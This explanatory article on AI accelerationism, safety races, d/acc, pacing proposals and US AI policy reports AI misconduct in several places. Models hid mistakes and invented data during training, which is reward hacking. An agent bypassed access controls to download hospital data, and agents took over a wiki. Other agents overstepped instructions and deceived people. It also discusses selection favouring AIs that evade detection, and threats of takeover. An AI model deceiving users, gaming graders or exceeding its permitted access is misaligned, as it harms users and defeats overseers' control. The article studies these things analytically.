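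Researchers have also put people into a simplified race. In the two-player game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices add to the company's risk of losing all its earnings at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and responded to their opponent's previous choice.

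In this game, the danger falls only on the company that takes the risk, which should discourage recklessness. Players who were losing still took more risk. A developer whose failure would mostly hurt other people has even less reason to hold back. But the players were not running real companies and had no customers to lose.

### Selection among AIs

In the race model, people choose how careful to be. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could produce dangerous AIs even if nobody made that choice. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Like Verdon, he cites Fisher's theorem and thinks variety makes a population adapt faster. But he applies this to a population of AIs, and the traits that help them spread may be bad for people.

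Natural selection happens when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some types spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions, since they have different goals and abilities, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies adopt some more widely than others. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent can also commit crimes that would go unnoticed, so it does better whenever such a crime is profitable. Firms that use it grow, and other firms copy them.

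Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads them at people's expense, whether or not they want anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts even an AI that helps people build smarter but less understandable AIs as selfish in this sense, because people lose some control. He also rejects the hope that AIs will keep humans around for variety, arguing that although a jury can outperform a single expert, adding toddlers to it doesn't help.

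The strength of this selection depends on how often people catch bad behaviour. Suppose one agent in a hundred cuts corners, and that this increases its business by 5 per cent a month relative to its rivals. Corner-cutters will have half the market after about eight years. If new versions arrive faster and they gain the same advantage every week, it takes less than two years. But if customers catch them about once a year and half leave each time, corner-cutters with the monthly advantage lose ground.

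One objection is that developers select AIs the way people bred wolves into dogs, by keeping the tame ones, and not the way nature selects wild animals. Hendrycks answers that an AI can spread just as well by appearing useful as by being useful, and some of OpenAI's training runs support him. According to IT-Online, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to their working notes during training to hide mistakes from the user. Some of these instructions told the model to invent missing historical data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when the automatic grader misses such cheating, it "pays out anyway", and the cheating becomes more likely next time.

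This selection happens inside one company, though, so a monopolist that trained models the same way would have the same problem. Competition makes the problem worse if it leaves the company less time to find the cheating, or if customers can't detect it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that would remain even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Ordinary people have influence today partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Labour earns about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending.

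If AI can do most of this work better, a firm that insists on human oversight will lose to one that lets AI make the decisions. Workers then earn less, so they have less influence over what businesses produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies paying those taxes can spend money on changing the laws. People might stay comfortable but have little say in decisions, or, in the worse case, demand from AI could raise land and energy prices until people can't afford necessities.

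More competition doesn't protect against this, because competition pushes firms to hand over control to AI. Verdon's balance among many AIs would not help either, since people can lose control without any AI seizing power. The argument also weakens Andreessen's claim that markets serve people, which holds only as long as people have money to spend.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from losing work to losing political power. Pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work, and governments treat them fairly well because they vote. Oil states are a closer comparison. Many governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their power. Millions of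 people who had lost their jobs might well interrupt that advance. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping this loss of power, which is a reason to work on one before people's votes and incomes weaken.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not make a more powerful model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

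The new promises look a lot like the race model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as it needs to, but only while it thinks it has a significant lead. If all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will match them. Otherwise, it makes no promise to delay. Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had been slow to act.

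The first policy had also set off some of the competition on safety that accelerationists expect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and some companies built similar filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic still promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if matching it would cost no more than the rival paid. Competition seems to spread precautions that are easy to adopt and discourage those that would make a company fall behind.

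The safety index that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in July 2025 fits this fairly well. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index*, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta got a D and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. No company did well, but the commercial leaders did best, perhaps because customers value safety, or because rich companies can afford more safety researchers.

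OpenAI's incidents are a harder test for market discipline. Forlini reports that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, and that it had learned of three of the June cases only in August or September. In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning in its own notes whether this was ethical. Many of the cases happened in training or testing, where customers could not see them. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them. Reuters, rather than a competitor, revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki.

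Outsiders have since found out more, partly because OpenAI let them. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* describes the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published in August. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list kept by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, covers several developers. It includes 25 cases that involve both overstepping instructions and deception, but none of the agents disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. In September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a joint letter on defending against AI cyberattacks. Competitors can evidently share safety findings, but they choose whether to share them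 and which ones.

OpenAI slowed down in August, which the race model would not predict. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Altman said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and a larger training run stayed on hold, according to thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. He promised that OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but also wanted broader intervention.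 A leading company can pause for two weeks and keep its place, but nobody has yet seen one hold back for long enough to lose it.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to his account, given most fully in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Anthropic's staff understand the risks but race anyway because they think nobody else will act responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that it would have to. His account is therefore better evidence of how developers justify the race than of any particular shortcut. He left two months before his shares would have vested, so a financial motive is unlikely.

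The Center for AI Safety published a statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes its charge that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people signed the statement, and Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Verdon, the founder of e/acc, among them. Verdon and Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, probably had different reasons for supporting it, since it objects both to losing control of AI and to concentrating power.

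Investors did not discount Anthropic's shares much for the risk that the signatories feared most. The company raised more than $81 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that its filing had presented the way each version of Claude helps to build the next as a "virtuous cycle" and a possible competitive advantage.

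### The race with China

The strongest reason for not slowing down alone is that somebody worse might get ahead. Applied to countries, the argument is that American rules would let China overtake the United States. This has some support, since Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones, and the two Chinese companies in the July 2025 index got the lowest safety grades.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that the race adds to the danger. Racing leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. It could also lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind seems worse, even though the United States would not win if its own developers lost control of their AI.

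The disagreement depends partly on how much slowing down would reduce American developers' chance of finishing first, and on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with losing control of AI. As a rough illustration, suppose that American developers have a 90 per cent chance of finishing first if they race, and that whoever finishes first has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If the Americans slow down, their own risk halves to 10 per cent, but their chance of finishing first falls to 60 per cent and China's risk stays the same. Slowing down then cuts the overall chance of losing control from 20 to 14 per cent, but raises the chance that China wins without losing control from 8 to 32 per cent. On these numbers, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks such a Chinese victory is at least a quarter as bad as losing control. If slowing down reduced the Americans' chance of finishing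 first by only 10 points, a Chinese victory would have to be at least as bad as losing control to justify racing. If China slowed down as well, neither side would have to accept a lower chance of winning to reduce the risk.

These figures are invented, but they show why so much depends on the size of the American lead and on whether "losing control" means a damaging accident or everyone's death. Verdon would rather die than live under a single all-powerful AI, so he could accept the harshest view of losing the race, but he would presumably feel the same if that AI were American.

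Coxon thinks fear of competition has become an excuse. He told Axios that inside Anthropic there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He is fairly optimistic about a deal between American labs, because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have made it more feasible. He doesn't think the world is on course to avoid a global race, and suggested that avoiding one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

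Sanders would pursue this through a treaty. Texas Public Radio reports that Bannon rejects the premise that China will win unless Americans hurry. Bannon's plan to cut China off from American AI would lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety, but it would not work for American open-weight models, which anyone in China can download.

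## Can some technologies be sped up and others held back?

A country that fears both runaway AI and a Chinese victory could try to change which technologies arrive first, rather than how fast technology advances overall. Nick Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risk. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies appear. He wanted them to delay technologies that raise the risk of extinction and speed up those that protect people from nature or from other inventions.

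### Buterin's alternative to e/acc

A month after Andreessen's *Manifesto*, Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed a version of this idea and described it to e/acc supporters as a more selective branch of their movement. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done far more good than harm. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars appear only as dips in a steep rise. He also thinks that even a decade's delay does great harm.

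But he denies that the profit motive alone leads to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. He argues that solar panels became cheap because people who worried about the climate paid for decades of research, not because of an inexorable "techno-capital machine".

These examples show that people can steer technology, but not that they can do it in time. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while the damage was still repairable. Buterin himself thinks AI is different, because a superintelligence that turned against people might leave nobody to repair the damage.

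He calls his programme d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. It depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning the cost of an attack compared with the cost of stopping it. If a $1,000 attack forces defenders to spend $1 million, offence has the advantage.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that the balance between attack and defence affects politics. Small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers protection and stays in charge permanently. He thinks even the most decentralised form of e/acc doesn't solve this problem, because giving everyone powerful tools doesn't help if the tools favour attackers.

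Buterin sorts defences into four fields. The two digital ones differ in whether people can easily agree on who the attacker is. The examples below come from his essays, and the last column adds a way an attacker could benefit from each.

| Field | Example | Possible use to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large physical things | Solar panels and batteries that work when the grid fails | Armies need power too |
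| Biology | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, vaccines | A vaccine can protect the side that releases a germ |
| Computer security | Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification | Criminals can also run secure software |
| Information | Community Notes, which add corrections to posts on the social network X | Organised groups can try to vote down accurate notes |

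To show how the biological defences would work together, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Most buildings already filter their air. When pocket testers detect the virus, 60 per cent of people put on masks, or stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

It is arithmetically plausible that two partial measures could together stop an outbreak. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that filters halve this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then cut their own transmission by 60 per cent, the average falls by 36 per cent, to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks because each person infects fewer than one other. Neither measure would be enough alone, and the filters start working before anyone has identified the virus.

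### If powerful AI arrives within a few years

Buterin found one criticism from AI safety advocates especially compelling. They said defences might be ready in half a century, but AI might match people in about three years and far surpass them three years later. In that case, speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough, so he considered two ways of holding back the dangerous ones.

The milder way is liability, which makes someone pay for damage that AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and because customers who can be sued will demand controllable products. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. He would even consider making owners liable when a hostile AI takes over their equipment, to give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

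Liability suits the accelerationists' view of knowledge because officials don't have to guess which technology is dangerous. Companies that expect to pay for harm will look for it themselves. But a court can't collect more than a company is worth, and it couldn't collect anything after human extinction. Armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster, would probably be exempt. Making the owners of hacked equipment liable would also force a small hospital to pay damages when it was itself a victim of the hack.

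If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that let it run only if three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could secretly exempt an army's chips. Consumer computers would be unaffected.

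If AI computing power doubled every year, a 90 per cent cut would take the world back about three years and a 99 per cent cut nearly seven. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. But he calls both proposals stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do within five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

Coinlive reports that one critic called the cut naive without military enforcement, which the critic said wouldn't happen. Buterin replied that it would be hard, but so would almost every other way of dealing with strong AI. The proposal is also in tension with d/acc, because all three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could switch off most of the world's AI by refusing. d/acc is supposed to avoid that kind of central control.

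### The Buterin–Verdon debate

Buterin and Verdon debated their positions at Frontier Tower in San Francisco on 4 March 2026, according to *Fear & Loathing in the Acceleration Lane* (2026). The chapter times that a16z crypto published with its recording of the two men show about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and about eight on whether to slow AI down, which gives some idea of their priorities.

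Verdon and Buterin are closest on open technology, because both fear concentrated power. Verdon mainly fears whoever gets far ahead in AI, and Buterin mainly fears governments. Buterin writes that even a cruel empire used to have limits, because officials couldn't watch everybody and soldiers could refuse orders. AI could do the watching and robots wouldn't refuse, so a very small group could rule a country. In polls he ran on three platforms, most respondents said they would rather delay a dangerous technology by ten years than let anyone monopolise it.

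Buterin and Verdon disagree about whether people can steer technology. Buterin thinks they have done it many times, while Verdon doubts that anyone can remove the worst outcomes and keep the breakthroughs. Verdon's main objection is to letting an authority sort technologies into good and bad. Buterin shares some of this distrust, so he prefers to speed up defensive technologies and would force a slowdown only in an emergency.

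If people chose to wait eight years instead of four for AI that matches human abilities, the arithmetic used earlier for one year's delay implies up to 240 million more deaths. To offset them, the extra four years would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least three percentage points. Buterin would use the time to build defences, but Verdon expects any attempt to wait to end in cheating or tyranny.

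Whether the later date is safer depends on how defences improve. If they improve mainly through vaccines and software repairs developed with better AI, a society that waits will have no more of these when the AI arrives. If they improve mainly through installing filters, training inspectors and updating old computers, four extra years would help a lot.

Verdon accepts synthetic successors, whereas Buterin wants developers to build tools that people direct, because he thinks superintelligent machines would treat even well-loved humans as pets. He doesn't expect people to keep control by giving orders, and compares the machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old but could surely talk the child into signing a release.

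His long-term solution is to connect people and machines more and more closely, eventually through brain implants, until the superintelligence is partly human. This may not survive competition either. In chess, human-computer teams were stronger than computers alone for some years, but the human now adds almost nothing.

### Slowing down in order to go faster

A few accelerationists now want a slower frontier for their own reasons. The essayist Venkatesh Rao made the case in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), published on 13 September during the argument over Amodei's call for pacing. He sums it up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a maxim from weapons training, where soldiers who hurry a reload tend to fumble it and take longer. On this view, pacing leads to more progress, so safety is not the only reason for it. Rao is no ally of the effective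 altruists, whose promise to solve AI safety he answered with "Now we have two problems" in the subtitle of an essay published four days later.

The maxim holds for AI only if haste causes interruptions that take up more time than it saves. Suppose developers at full speed have a 20 per cent chance each year of an accident that makes governments stop all work for three years. On average they will work for five years and then stop for three, averaging 62.5 per cent of full speed over the long run. If developers who work at 80 per cent of full speed have only a 5 per cent yearly chance of such an accident, they will average about 70 per cent. If each stoppage lasted only one year, the faster developers would average 83 per cent and the slower ones 76 per cent.

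The interruptions of 2026 were short. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks after the government's order, and OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks. A disaster might cause a much longer interruption. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, although rising costs had already cut orders sharply.

Pacing could also help people use the AI that already exists. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, let independent auditors check the figures, and cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, the capped share falls from 64 per cent to 19, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 per cent to 51. Buterin's emergency cut would reduce computing power for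 customers as well as for research.

They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

Zvi Mowshowitz sees less conflict over speed than the slogans suggest. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he writes that many opponents of pacing want AI to go fast, but that their idea of fast is "not all that fast" compared with what supporters of pacing expect. A cap that applies only to AI research done by AI might then leave progress at a speed that most accelerationists would welcome. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours growth, considers the similar possibility that a society could pace self-improvement and still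 have faster and broader AI progress than today.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson offers a less flattering explanation for the companies' support. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that they may be sincere, but notes that pacing would give them useful time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. An overhang is usually capability that people have not yet put to use. A company's interest in gaining that time doesn't make pacing wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the details.

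The main argument against Rao's maxim also concerns overhangs. One objection to a slowdown listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* is that faster work makes progress smoother. If a cap holds back training while the stock of chips doubles every year, a developer could suddenly use four times as much computing power when the cap is lifted after two years. Steady racing would have spread the same increase over the two years. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI extinction, rejects this argument on the grounds that hurrying towards superintelligence would be suicidal while nobody knows how to align it. A government could avoid most of the jump by lifting its cap gradually, or by limiting chip production too.

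Both Rao's case and Buterin's are weaker if one country's restraint lets another take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models' outputs and from methods that others have already proved. The article concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might even widen the lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. This undercuts Verdon's assumption that anyone who slows down loses, at least for a short slowdown by the leading country.

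A longer slowdown would need an agreement and a way to verify it. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, points out that American and Soviet negotiators could cap missiles because satellites could count them, whereas nobody can measure the speed of AI self-improvement from outside. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. This favours rules about chips, which inspectors can find, over rules about rates of progress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that nobody has yet worked out how to run a pacing policy. He expects governments to try one anyway, and fears they will choose a bad design if no better one is ready.

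### Can planners recognise a defence?

D/acc needs someone to decide which technologies are defensive. Accelerationists can cite Hayek's argument that nobody can predict what an invention will lead to. If that is right, officials and donors will sometimes speed up a weapon by mistake.

A finished vaccine is nearly always defensive, but the research behind it can be hard to classify. In 2001 a team in Canberra reported adding a gene to the virus that causes mousepox, a relative of smallpox, hoping to make a vaccine that would sterilise mice, which are a pest in Australia. The altered virus killed mice with natural resistance to mousepox and about half of those vaccinated against it.

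Research intended as defence can still be dangerous. Supporters of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly, say it helps prepare for pandemics. Buterin notes that several governments funded such work and that it may have caused Covid, though scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. He sees this as a warning about central control, but it is also a warning for d/acc, because the funders thought they were speeding up a defence.

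Fixed rules can go wrong even when their purpose is clear. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open source, but later judged that it was too closely tailored to the AI of its time. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, though that figure covered only the final training run. The bill's threshold also did not account for developers starting to use more of their computing power to run models than to train them.

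Software flaws are a harder case than vaccines, because an AI that finds them lets a bank repair its systems but also lets a thief break into them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that better tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders find nearly every flaw.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with the same probability, independently of each other. The table gives the average number of flaws that attackers find and defenders have not repaired:

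| Chance of finding each flaw | If defenders repair all they find | If they repair half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

As AI gets better at finding software flaws, the danger rises and then almost disappears if defenders repair everything they find, but it keeps rising if they repair only half. Whether this AI counts as defensive therefore depends on how quickly people can repair software, which the AI's developers don't control.

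Repairing software flaws looked like the bottleneck in 2026. Rival models could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had made Fable identify, so the ability to find flaws was already spreading. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), an opinion piece by a blockchain developer, predicted that AI would find flaws faster than people could fix them. AI can also write many of the repairs, but somebody still has to test and install them. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited. Two months later, the attack still reached more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

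So faster repair is a safer investment for d/acc than finding more flaws. The same reasoning suggests a way round Hayek's problem. Officials can pay for a clearly protective result and let companies work out how to achieve it. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity without choosing a panel design. In 2020 the American government's Operation Warp Speed backed six Covid vaccines based on three different technologies, because nobody knew which would work. Such programmes need far less foresight than a ban on dangerous research, since a payment for something useless wastes only the money. But they speed up good technologies without holding back bad ones.

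### Does defence need strong AI first?

Verdon claims that the antidote to harmful AI is better AI. If that were true of every defence, much of d/acc would fail, because developers would have to build the dangerous technology before they could protect anyone from it. Bostrom made a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, since a safe superintelligence could deal with the risks of nanotechnology, but not the other way round. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk and nanotechnology a 5 per cent risk, and a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 10 per cent if superintelligence comes first, but 14.5 per cent if nanotechnology does, because people face both dangers.

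This gives a reason to build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, but not before its own safeguards. Many of the defences Buterin lists don't need superintelligence. Engineers already know how to filter the air in a school, test a city's sewage for viruses and store solar power in batteries, and the main obstacle is money. These measures would also protect people if a superintelligence were the attacker, at least if it used a germ.

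Computer security depends more on AI. Formally verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took around 20 person-years. Everyday software runs to millions of lines, so nobody would pay people to write such proofs by hand. AI that writes proofs can make them affordable, and a proof checker can confirm the result, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The AI can also be quite narrow, since it doesn't have to act on its own, persuade anyone or run a company.

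When defenders need the strongest general model, they benefit from getting it before attackers do, because attackers who get the same model later will tend to find the same flaws. Anthropic's partners got this kind of early access to Mythos. But somebody has to select the partners, and the smaller organisations that are slowest to fix their software are also the least likely to be chosen.

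## How far have accelerationist arguments shaped United States policy?

Since January 2025 the US government has mostly chosen speed over caution in AI, and it gives many of the same reasons as Andreessen. Its orders and plans appeal to free markets and growth, but never to the thermodynamic arguments that some accelerationists make. Officials also talk at least as much about beating China, and similar wording doesn't prove that accelerationists changed anyone's mind. Industry money, party politics or the rivalry with China could have led to many of the same decisions.

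### California's veto

The first big fight, under a Democratic governor, was over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered safety measures for the most expensive models and would have imposed a form of liability on their developers. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Andreessen's firm campaigned hard against the bill, arguing that it would hurt start-ups and open models. But the industry was divided. Anthropic thought that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it although he owned an AI company.

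Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that it might risk "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. This part of the message resembles Andreessen's argument. But Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection supports a different rule, perhaps a wider one. He also agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

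Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law for frontier developers. The industry's campaign probably contributed to the veto, as did opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. But the campaign didn't persuade Newsom that, in Verdon's words, "no regulation is best".

### The 2025 orders and the Action Plan

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which revoked other Biden-era policies. In it, he attributes American leadership in AI to "the strength of our free markets", research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He also calls for AI systems free of "engineered social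 agendas", a conservative complaint that has little to do with growth.

Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump in July 2024. Andreessen says Biden officials had told him that the government would let only a few large companies build AI and that he shouldn't bother funding start-ups. If so, he had good reason to fear the concentration of power that Verdon warns about. He also had a large portfolio of start-ups to protect. Trump then made Sacks, another venture capitalist, his AI adviser.

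The administration published its full programme, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with the removal of red tape, because AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Verdon gives much the same reason for having no rules yet. The plan asks agencies to find and repeal regulations that slow AI down, and to consider a state's AI rules when they award funding. It also attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to complex regulation, and calls for a "try-first" culture.

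The Trump administration's AI plan gave open models their strongest official backing so far. It gives the usual reasons, such as independence for start-ups and access for researchers, which fit Verdon's case for spreading capability. But it adds that open models have "geostrategic value", because they could become the world's standard, and that the leading ones should be American. The plan came out six months after DeepSeek showed that a Chinese open model could compete with the best. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) notes that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

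The plan gives open models modest practical help. It leaves each developer free to decide whether to publish its weights, and recommends a better market for renting computing power and more resources for academics, but it offers no money to train an open model.

Other parts of the plan would suit a safety advocate. The plan acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends government research on interpreting and controlling AI, as well as better tests. It combines Verdon's preference for holding off on rules with some of the research his opponents want.

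Sacks's influence is easy to see here. According to a photograph caption in FedScoop (2025), Trump presented the plan at a summit hosted by the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and the Hill & Valley Forum, a group that brings together technology investors and politicians.

### The campaign against state laws

Accelerationists had less success in Congress. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz wanted national rules in place of state ones, while Republican governors, state attorneys general and Bannon opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

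The proposed ban on state AI laws had more support than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But the defeat showed that a large part of Trump's party would not give up state laws on child safety and deepfakes, or protections for musicians, for the sake of faster AI development.

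Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objects to a patchwork of 50 sets of state rules, which he thinks is hardest on start-ups, and accuses Colorado of forcing "ideological bias" into models through its law against algorithmic discrimination. The order combines arguments about growth, competition and rivalry with China with a partisan grievance.

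The White House's executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Sacks's office had a role in all six sections that instructed officials, either as a consultant or as joint author of a proposed law. The order also told the drafters of that law to leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, which suggests that the White House had learned from the Senate vote.

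Verdon's argument about variety doesn't clearly support federal preemption of state AI laws. Fifty states trying different approaches is the kind of exploration he praises in markets, and officials in one state can copy what works in another. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made this case in December 2026. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that barring them from passing new rules for three years would be "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

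The best reply is that AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so they may follow the strictest state's rules. California's rule would then apply in practice to Texas, and states would no longer be testing different rules. This is a fair objection to state rules about how developers build models, but a much weaker one to rules about how a school or an employer in one state uses them.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the states kept passing AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Montana, by contrast, passed a "right to compute" law in 2025 that is close to the protection for computing power that Verdon wants.

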